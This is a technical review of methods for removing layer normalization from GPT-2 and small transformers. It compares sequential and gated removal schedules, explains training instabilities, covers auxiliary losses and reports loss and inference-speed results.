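A first-position token whose standard deviation is ten times the fixed scale ends up at ten times its normalized size under either mixture. Dividing by a weighted average of $\sigma$ and the constant, with 90% of the weight still on $\sigma$, makes the output only 1.1 times its normalized size, compared with 1.9 times for TaperNorm at $g=0.9$. Halfway through, the factors are 1.8 and, for TaperNorm, 5.5. Mixing the divisors therefore delays most of the disturbance from very large vectors until late in the process, while TaperNorm spreads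 it evenly over the gate's movement.

For unusually small vectors, it is TaperNorm that makes the slower change at first. It isn't obvious which path is better. The most extreme vector in GPT-2 is the first token's, which is unusually large. That might favour mixing the divisors, but delaying most of a tenfold change leaves the model less time to adapt to it.

### Keeping or removing the final normalization

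Kanavalau and colleagues test two variants. Internal-Taper phases out every normalization layer inside the blocks but leaves the final one fully active. All-Taper phases out the final one too, using the same gate.

The final normalization layer is handled differently because it prevents the model from lowering its loss simply by making the residual stream, and hence the logits, larger. To replace this limit when the layer is removed, All-Taper adds a loss term that pulls the stream's scale at that point towards a fixed target.

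Internal-Taper is only a partial solution for interpretability. Everything before the final normalization can be analyzed without a variable scale, and researchers can compare the sizes of all paths to the logits at a given position because the final normalization scales them by the same factor. But deleting a component still changes that factor, so direct logit attribution remains an approximation. All-Taper removes this problem, leaving non-linear operations only in attention and the MLP neurons.

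### Training small models from scratch

In the experiments on TinyStories, a dataset of simple synthetic children's stories, Kanavalau and colleagues start closing the gate 5% of the way through training, rather than removing normalization from a finished model as in the GPT-2 work.

They trained transformers with 1 to 30 million parameters, using six random seeds for each setting. Every model has eight blocks with 16 attention heads each, and the width of the residual stream ranges from 64 to 512 entries. The baseline uses RMSNorm throughout. Each training step covers 16 sequences of 512 tokens. Models with the two smallest widths trained for 500,000 steps, the next for 750,000 and the largest for a million, or 4.1 to 8.2 billion tokens. Each run took between 4.3 and 15.4 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

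Validation loss rose by 0.7% to 1.5% with Internal-Taper and by 0.8% to 1.8% with All-Taper, compared with the baseline. For the 30-million-parameter models the average losses were:

| Model | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm baseline | 1.2768 | |
| Internal-Taper | 1.2859 | 0.71% |
| All-Taper | 1.2868 | 0.78% |

A rise of 0.009 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 0.9% less probability, in the geometric mean. The gap between the two variants is smaller than the reported spread of the All-Taper runs, so at this size, removing the final normalization as well does not clearly raise the loss further.

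The All-Taper average at 9 million parameters excludes one of the six seeds as an outlier, which suggests that full removal is less dependable than the averages imply. Kanavalau and colleagues also describe Internal-Taper as the more robust variant.

These percentages are lowest for the largest models, which is encouraging for scaling. But those models also trained for twice as many steps as the smallest ones, so the gate closed more slowly. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of a longer taper.

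The experiment shows that training can finish without normalization, but not that most of training can happen without it. The gate starts to close after the first 5% of training and closes fully only at the end. It is still at 0.5 halfway through the decay, and at about 0.02 with a tenth of the decay left. The learning rate falls from its peak to zero along the same cosine over the same steps, so the weights are hardly changing by the time normalization is almost gone.

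### How much faster is the finished model?

A folded model does less computation for each token, and Kanavalau and colleagues measure the difference on the 30-million-parameter Internal-Taper model, again on one H100. The method removes all 16 normalization layers inside the model's blocks and keeps the final one.

The more realistic test generates text one token at a time while storing the attention keys and values of earlier tokens, as deployed language models normally do. Replacing the internal RMSNorm layers with explicit multiplications by fixed numbers raised throughput by a factor of up to 1.14, or up to 1.18 when those multiplications were folded into the next weights.

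They also timed forward passes over whole sequences, without stored keys and values. The model ran 1.08 to 1.15 times as fast as the baseline before folding and 1.13 to 1.22 times as fast after it. For a single sequence of 256 tokens, throughput rose from 79,300 tokens per second to 90,800 before folding and 96,800 after it. For four sequences of 512 tokens, the folded model was only 1.13 times as fast as the baseline, because attention and the MLP layers account for more of the work.

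A large language model would probably gain less from removing normalization. The arithmetic in a normalization layer grows linearly with the width of the residual stream, while the arithmetic in the weight matrices grows with its square, so normalization is a smaller share of the computation in a wider model. An optimized program can also recover part of the saving without changing the model, by combining normalization with neighbouring operations. All these measurements come from one small model on one combination of hardware and software.

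### Compared with removing layers one at a time

In the GPT-2 experiments, Kanavalau and colleagues timed the gate to match the sequential method of Baroni and colleagues. The gate starts to close at about the step where the sequential method removes the first normalization layer, and it reaches zero at about the step where that method removes the last.

| | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
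| Sequential: first to last removal | 20–104 | 20–188 | 30–534 | 50–722 |
| TaperLN: gate starts and finishes closing | 25–100 | 20–200 | 30–500 | 50–700 |
| Largest change in the gate per step | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Training steps with the gate closed | 200 | 300 | 100 | 100 |

The total number of steps for each model is also the same, so the experiments show only that a gate reaches broadly similar losses on the same schedule. They don't show whether it could remove layer normalization with less data.

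The gate clearly leaves fewer choices to make. The sequential protocol needs an order for the three groups of layers, with a starting step and a gap for each group. TaperLN needs only the steps at which the gate starts and finishes closing, and it doesn't split the attention layer's normalization into one piece for the queries and keys and another for the values. Kanavalau and colleagues say that TaperLN required no significant tuning. That claim is slightly weaker than it sounds, because they took their fine-tuning settings and the approximate timing of the taper from Baroni and colleagues, who had already done considerable tuning for the larger models.

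Sequential removal changes each layer completely in one step while most of the others stay as they are. The MLP inputs change first, and in GPT-2 XL they have hundreds of steps to adapt before the last value input changes. With a shared gate, every tapered layer changes a little at every step, and they all become fully linear at the same time. This makes a jump in the loss harder to diagnose, because it can't be traced to a single removal.

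The one restriction Baroni and colleagues couldn't relax was the gap between removals of normalization for the value inputs. TaperLN phases out normalization for all the value inputs at once, along with all the other normalization, so a model doesn't need to finish adapting to one removal before the next begins. The size of the change at each step may matter more than the number of layers that change. The evidence is indirect, because the two sets of GPT-2 experiments also use different auxiliary losses. Baroni and colleagues penalize differences in scale between tokens, while Kanavalau and colleagues hold the scale near a fixed value, and either loss could make removal more stable.

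## Why does training become unstable, and what stabilizes it?

The loss often jumps when a layer switches from normalization to a fixed scale, and sometimes the gradients explode and ruin the run. Baroni and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the fixed scale and the tokens' actual standard deviations, which is worst for a few tokens with unusually large vectors. Kanavalau and colleagues point out a different problem, which is that a model without final normalization can lower its loss just by enlarging its logits. The mismatch can disrupt training as soon as the first layer changes, but this kind of logit growth becomes possible only when removal of the final normalization begins.

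### How the runs fail

Heimersheim found that freezing the normalization in every layer of GPT-2 Small at once ruined the model, while removing it in stages caused loss spikes from which the model recovered. In the 2025 runs, Baroni and colleagues saw the largest loss spikes while removing normalization from the MLP inputs. Removing it from the query-key and value inputs caused only small spikes, but gradients exploded most often during the value stage. The published loss curves don't show those explosions because they come from runs that succeeded.

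The large MLP spikes may come more from the order of removal than from the MLP layers themselves. Every published schedule removes normalization from the MLP inputs first, when the model has had little time to adjust. In GPT-2 Small, the first removal comes at step 20, before the 25-step learning-rate warm-up ends. Without a schedule that starts with the value inputs, the effects of removal order and layer type can't be separated.

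In some runs the gradients exploded gradually over several steps, and in others the model failed in a single step. Waiting longer between layer normalization removals helped with the gradual explosions. Tuning the learning rate and using larger batches helped in general, but Baroni and colleagues still describe the procedure as unreliable and often had to restart from saved checkpoints.

### Tokens that don't fit the constant

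The first token in a prompt is the clearest case of a mismatch. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of this token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. The growth happens at layer 2 in Small and over layers 7 to 13 in XL, and the vector shrinks again in the last few layers. End-of-text tokens also have unusually large standard deviations.

With a fixed scale $c$ in place of LayerNorm, a token whose standard deviation $\sigma$ is ten times $c$ reaches the next layer ten times as large as it would with LayerNorm. In the backward pass, LayerNorm multiplies a gradient at right angles to the token's vector by $1/\sigma$, while the fixed scale multiplies it by $1/c$, so this gradient also becomes ten times as large.

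These factors can compound from layer to layer. Suppose each attention or MLP layer normally adds 2% to the gradient during backpropagation. Over the 24 such layers in GPT-2 Small, the gradient grows by a factor of $1.02^{24}\approx1.6$. If a token's inputs are ten times too large, each layer adds 20% instead, and the factor becomes $1.2^{24}\approx79$. Over the 96 layers of XL, the same change raises the factor from about 6.7 to 40 million. These numbers greatly exaggerate the danger, because real gradients don't add up this neatly and the first token is oversized in only some of the layers. But they illustrate how a mismatch that is tolerable in Small could make training fail in XL.

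The value inputs may be especially vulnerable because attention spreads the error to other tokens. In an MLP layer, an oversized first token directly affects only its own position, but in an attention layer, later tokens read its value. Suppose a head gives half its attention to the first token, with value $v_1$, and the other half to tokens whose average value is $\bar v$. Ignoring biases, the switch changes its output as follows:

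$$0.5\,v_1+0.5\,\bar v\quad\longrightarrow\quad5\,v_1+0.5\,\bar v$$

Every later token with the same attention pattern receives this error. In the backward pass, the gradients from all those tokens add up at the first token's value. Baroni and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it would fit the explosions they saw during the value stage.

The fixed scale may also increase attention to the first token. *The curious case of the bos token*, a LessWrong post about the beginning-of-sequence token, reports that enlarging one very large entry in that token's vector raised the attention paid to the token in 99.9% of the heads and positions from layer 4 to layer 11. Layer normalization shrank the entry by a factor of roughly 100. If ordinary tokens have standard deviations about a tenth of the first token's, a constant chosen for them would shrink the entry by a factor of only about 10. This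 evidence is only suggestive because the experiment changed one entry, not the whole vector.

Baroni and colleagues found more direct evidence while trying to repair the 2024 method. Heimersheim had given the first position its own constant, but a bug prevented the code from applying it correctly. Once Baroni and colleagues found and fixed the bug, removing layer normalization went more smoothly. Removing the first position's constant at the end of fine-tuning then almost always caused a loss spike from which the model couldn't recover. One would expect both results if the first token's size is a major source of instability.

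The bug also makes the 2024 results harder to interpret. Separate constants seemed a likely reason one of those runs survived the removal of all its value inputs at once, but the first-position constant may not have been working properly. That could also explain why the 2024 models tolerated losing their special constants at the end, since they may already have adapted to training without a correctly applied first-position constant.

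Even with the bug fixed, training still broke down without warning for the larger models, Large and XL, so either the first token isn't the only cause or a separate constant doesn't fully solve the problem.

A constant can also be wrong for ordinary tokens. Baroni and colleagues found that the outdated constants of the 2024 method caused large updates and instability. They then tried recomputing the average from the group of sequences in memory at that moment. This was also unstable when the group was small, presumably because an unrepresentative group sometimes gave a bad average, but larger groups often worked. They next tried a sliding window over recent groups, before an exponential moving average fixed the problem.

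### Penalizing differences between tokens

A better average can't fix the mismatch for the first token. For that, Baroni and colleagues rely on their auxiliary loss, which they add to the usual cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathbb E_{b,s}\big[(\sigma_{b,s}-\hat\sigma)^2\big],\qquad \hat\sigma=\frac1{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal M}\sigma_{b,s}$$

$\sigma_{b,s}$ is again the standard deviation of a single token's vector, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The set $\mathcal M$ contains every position except the first in each sequence and those with an end-of-text token. The target $\hat\sigma$ is therefore the average over ordinary tokens, but the penalty applies to all tokens, which pushes the standard deviations of the excluded tokens towards that average.

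For example, take a sequence of 1,024 tokens in which the first has a standard deviation of 100 and all the others have 10. The target is the average excluding the first token, which is 10. With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty is $0.1\times90^2/1024\approx0.79$, which is large compared with a cross-entropy of about 3. If the first token's standard deviation falls to 12, the penalty drops to 0.0004. Including the first token would barely change the target, because one token in 1,024 hardly moves the average.

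The auxiliary loss fell quickly at the start of fine-tuning, and Baroni and colleagues report that the cross-entropy curves had been spikier without it. In the preprint, they write that an early protocol without the auxiliary loss worked on Small but did not scale to larger models. In their post about the project, they write that the original method worked on both Small and Medium but failed on Large and XL because of gradient explosions. The two statements may refer to different versions of the protocol. The switch to recomputed averages was another important change, so the success on Large and XL doesn't show how much the auxiliary loss contributed on its own.

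It's also unclear why the auxiliary loss works so well. Baroni and colleagues apply it only at the final normalization, because every token's residual stream passes through it. But in the original GPT-2 models, the first token's residual stream is largest in the middle layers and shrinks before the end. A model could therefore satisfy the penalty while the first token stayed very large in the middle layers, where it would still disrupt the attention and MLP layers. In practice the first token stops growing like this, and Baroni and colleagues observed the same change in runs without the auxiliary loss. Fine-tuning with fixed scales therefore seems to even out the tokens' sizes by itself, and the auxiliary loss may mainly make this happen earlier or more smoothly.

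### Why logits can grow without the final normalization

Let $x$ be a token's vector just before the final normalization $N$, and let $U$ be the unembedding matrix. The logits are $u=U\,N(x)$, and the loss is $\ell$. In *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference*, Kanavalau and colleagues study the radial part of the gradient, the component along $x$, which can change the length of $x$.

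Their first proposition is that final normalization makes this radial part zero. The proof is short. Multiplying $x$ by any positive number $\alpha$ leaves $N(x)$ unchanged, and therefore leaves the loss unchanged. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\alpha$ is then zero, and at $\alpha=1$ this derivative is the inner product of the gradient with $x$:

$$0=\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\ell(\alpha x)\Big|_{\alpha=1}=\langle\nabla_x\ell,\;x\rangle$$

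This is exact when $\epsilon$, the tiny constant in the normalization formula, is zero. It holds for any differentiable loss, but it doesn't bound the logits, because the model can still enlarge them by increasing the learned gain or the entries of $U$.

The second proposition covers a model without final normalization, where $u=Ux$. Let $p$ be the probabilities that softmax gives and $y$ the correct token. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p$ minus a vector with a 1 at position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. So the radial part is

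$$\langle\nabla_x\ell,\;x\rangle=\sum_i p_iu_i-u_y$$

Now suppose the correct token has the highest logit, and let $m>0$ be its lead over the runner-up. Every other logit is at most $u_y-m$, and together the other tokens have probability $1-p_y$. The weighted average $\sum_i p_iu_i$ is therefore at most $u_y-(1-p_y)m$, which gives

$$\langle\nabla_x\ell,\;x\rangle\le-(1-p_y)\,m<0$$

Training moves against the gradient, so a small step makes $x$ longer. Kanavalau and colleagues call the resulting growth "logit chasing".

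The table shows the effect with a vocabulary of only two tokens. The first logit belongs to the correct token, and a negative number in the last column means that a gradient step would lengthen the vector.

| Logits | Probability of the correct token | Loss | Radial part of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.238 |
| (4, 0) | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.072 |
| (8, 0) | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | −0.003 |
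| (0, 2) | 0.119 | 2.127 | +1.762 |
| (0, 4) | 0.018 | 4.018 | +3.928 |

If the first of two tokens is correct, doubling the logits from (2, 0) to (4, 0) cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018, although the ranking of the tokens hasn't changed. The gradient favoring larger logits weakens as they grow but never reaches zero. When the wrong token has the larger logit, doubling the logits almost doubles the loss, so the gradient favors smaller logits.

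Those wrong predictions limit how far the logits should grow. Suppose a model gives the logits (2, 0) in many similar contexts and its preferred token is correct 88.1% of the time, which matches the probability it assigns. The pushes from right and wrong predictions then cancel on average. If the token is correct 95% of the time, the average push is about −0.14, and the logits grow until the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Only a model that is always right would gain from growing its logits forever. Next-token prediction is too uncertain for that, so the proposition explains why logits may grow but doesn't establish that they will grow without limit. The proposition also describes a step on the vector $x$ itself, whereas real training changes the weights, which affect the vectors of all tokens together.

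### Holding the scale at a fixed target

To limit this growth, Kanavalau and colleagues use an auxiliary loss with a fixed target $s$. With RMSNorm, the loss for one token is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{fixed}}(x)=\lambda\,(r-s)^2,\qquad r=\mathrm{RMS}(x)$$

They track the average scale of the stream during the warm-up and freeze $s$ at that value when the gate starts to close. Their third proposition is that this loss always pushes the scale back towards $s$. The gradient of $r$ is $x/(Hr)$, where $H$ is the number of entries in the vector, so the chain rule gives

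$$\nabla_x\mathcal L_{\mathrm{fixed}}=\frac{2\lambda(r-s)}{Hr}\,x,\qquad \langle\nabla_x\mathcal L_{\mathrm{fixed}},\;x\rangle=2\lambda\,r\,(r-s)$$

The second formula again ignores $\epsilon$. A gradient step shortens the vector when it is too long ($r-s$ is positive) and lengthens it when it is too short. For LayerNorm, the standard deviation replaces $r$, and the gradient step acts on the vector after mean subtraction.

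The scale settles where this push balances the push from cross-entropy, which is not exactly at the target. For example, suppose a two-token model is always right and its logits are proportional to $r$, with values (2, 0) when $r=s$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a target of 1, the two pushes balance at $r\approx1.49$, where the logits are about (3, 0). With a target of 10, they balance at $r\approx10.12$, where the logits have grown by only about 1%. The same $\lambda$ therefore restrains a large residual stream much more strongly than a small one.

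Kanavalau and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.1 for GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large and 0.01 for XL. Baroni and colleagues use 0.1 for Small and Medium, 0.03 for Large and 0.01 for XL. Neither paper explains why XL has the lowest weight. One possible reason is that its residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer, which could leave it with a large scale after 48 blocks.

The batch-dependent target used by Baroni and colleagues can't prevent growth that all tokens share, because $\hat\sigma$ rises too. The next table compares the two penalties for a sequence of 1,024 tokens, with $\lambda=0.1$ and a fixed target of 10.

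| Standard deviations in the sequence | Batch-dependent target | Fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First token 100, all others 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| All 20 | 0 | 10 |

The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues and the fixed-target loss both penalize an oversized first token, but only the fixed-target loss penalizes a doubling of the whole residual stream. In the sequential protocol, this difference doesn't affect the radial gradient until the last removal, because the final normalization stays active until then. For the remaining 66 to 312 steps, the auxiliary loss does not stop all the tokens from growing together, and Baroni and colleagues' finished models are indeed overconfident. A fixed target restricts the stream but not the gain or the unembedding matrix, so changes to either can still increase the logits.

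### What the experiments tested

Kanavalau and colleagues tested the logit-growth explanation by comparing versions of a model trained on TinyStories. They trained Internal-Taper, All-Taper and a version that phased out only the final normalization, all without the fixed-target loss. They then repeated Internal-Taper and All-Taper with it.

Without the auxiliary fixed-target loss, the average length of the logit vector could grow rapidly during training in models that lost their final normalization. Adding the loss strongly suppressed this growth in the model with no normalization at all. Gradient size followed the same pattern. Without the loss, it depended mainly on whether the model kept its final normalization, not on whether it kept the internal normalization layers. With the loss, the gap in gradient size between Internal-Taper and All-Taper largely disappeared.

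This is good evidence that the final normalization controls the scale of the logits and that the auxiliary loss can provide much of the same control. It is weaker evidence about confidence, because adding 10 to every logit, for example, can make the vector longer without changing any probability. The experiment also doesn't show how training would go with neither safeguard, since Kanavalau and colleagues compare final validation losses only for the baseline and the two versions with the auxiliary loss. They also clipped the gradients, scaling them down whenever their total length exceeded 1, which stops a very large gradient from causing an equally large update.

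Logit growth of this kind also cannot explain the explosions that Baroni and colleagues saw during the value stage, because the final normalization was still active and so the radial part of the gradient was zero. The most plausible cause so far is the mismatch between the constant and the actual standard deviations. However, the evidence for this comes from repairs made while the method was being developed, not from a controlled comparison. Baroni and colleagues present this explanation as their belief, and the ICLR 2026 slides for *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* list the causes of instability as an open question.

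To test this, researchers could repeat the removal on GPT-2 Large with correct constants for the first position and the end-of-text tokens, with and without the auxiliary loss, and count how many runs explode. Running the two auxiliary losses on the same removal schedule would also show whether GPT-2 needs a fixed scale or only similar scales across tokens. Neither team reports such a comparison.

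Another problem from 2024 remains unexplained. In the two runs where the learning rate declined, Heimersheim saw the loss start to rise again long after removing the last normalization layer, even though a falling learning rate normally makes training more stable. Growing logits are one possible cause, since these models had no final normalization and no auxiliary loss, but Heimersheim doesn't report measuring the logits.

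## How much does performance fall, and does model size matter?

Removing layer normalization from GPT-2 raises its loss by at most about 0.07 nats on text similar to the fine-tuning data, compared with a model that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalization. The gap is largest for GPT-2 Small, so it doesn't grow steadily with model size up to GPT-2 XL. Performance falls more on text with unusual formatting, especially in the larger models. One version of GPT-2 XL without normalization fails completely on three of 10,000 documents.

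### Choosing a fair baseline

The original GPT-2 is a poor baseline, because removing normalization takes hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, which changes the loss by itself. OpenWebText approximates GPT-2's original training data, so a model fine-tuned on it gets better at predicting it even if the model keeps its normalization. In Baroni and colleagues' experiments, the vanilla control, which was fine-tuned with normalization in place, had a lower loss than the original by 0.088 nats for Small, 0.076 for Medium, 0.038 for Large and 0.077 for XL.

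All four improvements are larger than the increase in loss from removing normalization. The LN-free models therefore have a lower OpenWebText loss than the original GPT-2 at every size, and comparing them with the originals would make it seem that removing normalization improves a model.

The bias is reversed on The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of many kinds of text, including source code and legal documents, because fine-tuning on OpenWebText makes GPT-2 slightly worse at predicting it. For example, on a filtered version of The Pile, the LN-free Large model's loss is 0.081 nats higher than the original's. But the control, which keeps all its normalization, is also 0.073 nats worse than the original, so removing normalization accounts for only about 0.009 nats. Baroni and colleagues measure each gap from whichever of the two baselines has the lower loss, which on The Pile is always the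 original. Their published gaps there are therefore larger than the ones below, which all use the control.

### GPT-2 Small in 2024

Heimersheim fine-tuned three control models with layer normalization so that each LN-free run could be compared with a similar run. The table pairs each LN-free run with the control that has the closest schedule and length.

| Run | Steps (control) | OpenWebText (control) | The Pile (control) | HellaSwag (control) |
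|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 850 (1,000) | 3.130 (2.989) | 3.057 (2.880) | 29.17% (29.82%) |
| v2 | 1,000 (1,000) | 3.014 (2.989) | 2.926 (2.880) | 29.54% (29.82%) |
| v3 | 2,450 (2,000) | 3.010 (2.978) | 2.931 (2.905) | 29.39% (29.64%) |
| v4 | 1,200 (1,200) | 3.000 (2.966) | 2.900 (2.850) | 29.51% (30.01%) |
| v5 | 1,100 (1,200) | 3.006 (2.966) | 2.930 (2.850) | 29.52% (30.01%) |

The LN-free model with the lowest loss, v4, is 0.034 nats worse than its control on OpenWebText and 0.050 nats worse on The Pile. A gap of 0.034 nats means the model assigns about 3% less probability to the correct next token. The smallest OpenWebText gap is v2's, at 0.025 nats. The learning-rate schedule of v4 and v5 helped the control at least as much as it helped the LN-free models.

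These OpenWebText losses probably make the LN-free models look slightly better than they are, because Heimersheim evaluated the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run.

In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a short passage, so guessing gives 25%. In the paper's text, Heimersheim compares v4's 29.5% with 30.0% "for the original GPT2-small model", but the results table lists 30.0% for the fine-tuned control and 29.56% for the original. Neither difference from v4 means much, because GPT-2 Small is barely better than guessing and the benchmark has about 10,000 questions, which gives each score a standard error of nearly half a percentage point. But all five LN-free runs score below their controls, so there may be a small real drop.

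Heimersheim converted the gap in loss into a difference in model size using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that predict loss from a model's size and training data. The 0.05-nat gap on The Pile corresponds roughly to having a model of 93 million parameters instead of 117 million, for the same computing budget. (OpenAI originally gave GPT-2 Small's size as 117 million, but the usual count is now 124 million.) The smaller gap on OpenWebText would correspond to a smaller loss of parameters. Heimersheim considers 0.05 nats significant by the standards of modern language models and doesn't expect anyone to remove normalization from a production model. Samples of text generated by the two models showed no notable difference in quality.

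### Four sizes and three methods

Baroni and colleagues extended the comparison to Medium, Large and XL. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, the revised version of their TaperNorm paper, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) fine-tuned the same four models with a shared gate. Internal-TaperLN keeps the final normalization, while All-TaperLN and the sequential method remove all normalization.

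Both teams evaluate on OpenWebText, The Pile and a filtered version of The Pile. Baroni and colleagues made the filtered version after noticing very high losses on a few tokens. They compared a million samples from each dataset and found tokens that occur in The Pile but never in OpenWebText, such as tabs, non-breaking spaces, carriage returns and form feeds. They then removed every sequence containing one of these tokens. Losses on the filtered version therefore measure how the models handle text that resembles their fine-tuning data at least in its formatting.

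The next table gives all the losses, with the difference from the control in brackets. The differences come from the unrounded figures.

| Text | Size | Original | Control | Sequential removal | Internal-TaperLN | All-TaperLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 (+0.067) | 3.058 (+0.046) | 3.069 (+0.056) |
| | Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 (+0.025) | 2.755 (+0.016) | 2.772 (+0.033) |
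| | Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 (+0.014) | 2.628 (+0.004) | 2.623 (−0.001) |
| | XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 (+0.025) | 2.514 (+0.035) | 2.531 (+0.051) |
| The Pile | Small | 2.845 | 2.851 | 2.885 (+0.034) | 2.838 (−0.013) | 2.833 (−0.019) |
| | Medium | 2.516 | 2.575 | 2.658 (+0.083) | 2.594 (+0.019) | 2.625 (+0.050) |
| | Large | 2.532 | 2.623 | 2.750 (+0.127) | 2.786 (+0.163) | 2.654 (+0.031) |
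| | XL | 2.444 | 2.467 | 130.220 (+127.752) | 2.530 (+0.063) | 2.650 (+0.183) |
| The Pile, filtered | Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 (+0.065) | 2.837 (+0.026) | 2.842 (+0.030) |
| | Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 (+0.063) | 2.594 (+0.021) | 2.619 (+0.047) |
| | Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 (+0.009) | 2.491 (−0.016) | 2.481 (−0.026) |
| | XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 (+0.017) | 2.384 (+0.002) | 2.400 (+0.018) |

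For complete removal, the fair comparison is between the sequential method and All-TaperLN. All-TaperLN has the lower loss in nine of the twelve rows, including all those for Small and Large. The sequential method has the lower loss on OpenWebText for Medium and XL, by 0.007 and 0.025 nats. On filtered text, the losses of the two XL models differ by less than 0.001 nats.

Internal-TaperLN beats the sequential method in ten rows but does worse on OpenWebText for XL and on the unfiltered Pile for Large. Its task is easier, though, because it keeps one normalization layer.

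Comparing the two TaperLN variants gives an estimate of how much removing the final normalization raises the loss. On OpenWebText, the increase is 0.010 nats for Small, 0.017 for Medium and 0.016 for XL. For Large, removing it seems to lower the loss on all three datasets, and All-TaperLN has a slightly lower loss than the control on OpenWebText. This is probably because fine-tuning runs differ by at least a few thousandths of a nat for unrelated reasons, such as small differences between the two teams' training code, since a real benefit at only one model size would be strange. Kanavalau and colleagues did not train their own control but used the losses of the one that Baroni and colleagues had released.

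The amount of evaluation text is a smaller source of error. For XL, Baroni and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals calculated from 1,000 sequences of filtered text. The LN-free model has a loss of 2.568 (2.560 to 2.576), and the control has a loss of 2.540 (2.532 to 2.548). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between these two models is real. The main table uses about 20 times as much text, which should shrink the intervals to about ±0.002. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds would show how much the gaps vary between runs, but neither team reports doing this for GPT-2.

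### Does the gap grow with size?

In 2024, Heimersheim worried that normalization might do more in larger models, so that removing it would be impossible or would hurt performance much more. On OpenWebText, neither has happened in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. With the sequential method, the gap in loss falls from 0.067 nats for Small to 0.014 for Large, then rises to 0.025 for XL. With All-TaperLN, it falls from 0.056 to about zero, then rises to 0.051.

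A fixed gap matters more in a large model, however, because each further reduction in loss takes more parameters. The GPT-2 family gives a rough way to correct for this. Suppose the controls' OpenWebText loss falls in a straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count between one size and the next. Each LN-free model from the sequential method then matches a smaller model with normalization:

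| Model | Actual parameters | Equivalent size with normalization | Effective loss of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million | 96 million | 23% |
| Medium | 355 million | 322 million | 9% |
| Large | 774 million | 702 million | 9% |
| XL | 1.56 billion | 1.38 billion | 12% |

The figure for Small comes from extending the line below the smallest model, but it is close to Heimersheim's estimate of 93 million. On this measure too, removal hurts the larger models no more than it hurts Small. The slight rise from Large to XL could be the start of a trend, but one run at each size is not enough to tell.

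The learning rate, removal schedule and recovery time also differ between the models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. A better schedule for Small might close some of its gap to the others. The 2024 results suggest that one exists, because v4 came within 0.034 nats of its control on the same architecture.

On the unfiltered Pile, by contrast, the sequential method's gap grows with each increase in model size, from 0.034 to 0.083 to 0.127, and the average becomes extremely large at XL. Both TaperLN variants also do much worse on Large or XL than on Small.

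Heimersheim found that removal raised the loss more on The Pile than on OpenWebText, but left open whether LN-free models generalize worse, partly because removal also brought the losses on the two datasets closer together. The results on filtered text partly answer this question. The sequential method's gap for Large and XL is smaller there than on OpenWebText, so these models perform well on unfamiliar subjects and styles. They perform badly on text containing tokens that were missing from their fine-tuning data.

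Average losses on the unfiltered Pile are unreliable even for ordinary models. The original GPT-2 Large has a slightly higher loss there than the original GPT-2 Medium (2.532 against 2.516), although its loss is 0.10 nats lower on the filtered set.

### The three documents that break GPT-2 XL

The LN-free XL model from the sequential method has an average loss of 130.2 on The Pile, far above the 10.8 of a uniform guess. Yet for most of the text this model performs almost as well as the original:

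| Loss per token on The Pile | XL original | XL LN-free |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.44 | 130.22 |
| Median | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Upper end of the central 95% | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| Upper end of the central 99.9% | 43.0 | 48.6 |

Baroni and colleagues traced the difference to three of the 10,000 sequences. The tokens in these three sequences must have an average loss of roughly 425,000 nats to raise the average of the whole set from about 2.5 to 130. This is consistent with the published excerpts, where many tokens have losses in the hundreds of thousands.

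One of the three sequences contains a court opinion on health-insurance regulations, where a form feed (an old control character for starting a new page) follows a page number. Another starts with tab-indented Go code, and the third starts with a software licence and a C++ file, also full of tabs. In each sequence, the first token with a loss above 50 comes directly after a line break. Baroni and colleagues conclude that these tokens and combinations, which did not occur in the fine-tuning data, make the model far too confident that the true next token will not come next.

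An unseen token doesn't seem to be enough by itself to cause a failure. Tabs are the most common of the unseen tokens, with more than four million occurrences in a million samples of The Pile, but only three sequences out of 10,000 fail. In the Go file, the loss is 51 on the first tab and stays at or below 36 for more than 100 tokens afterwards. It then jumps to 599,915 on the brackets in "func init()" and stays extremely high, even on common words such as "in" (10,737). The trigger therefore seems to involve a longer stretch of context, though nobody has identified it.

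A model with normalization cannot fail this badly. If $u$ is the vector of logits, $y$ the correct token and $V$ the number of possible tokens, then

$$\ell=\ln\sum_j e^{u_j-u_y}\;\le\;\ln V+\max_j\,(u_j-u_y)$$

For GPT-2, $\ln V$ is 10.8, so a loss of 599,915 requires some wrong token to have a logit about 599,900 higher than the correct token's. The final LayerNorm gives every standardized vector a length of at most $\sqrt H$, which is 40 in XL. Since the gain, the bias and the unembedding are fixed after training, this limits the difference between any two logits. A fixed scale removes that limit, so if an unusual input makes the residual stream 1,000 times as large, the logits grow by about the same factor. Fixed scales in earlier layers also let an oversized vector grow further from layer to layer.

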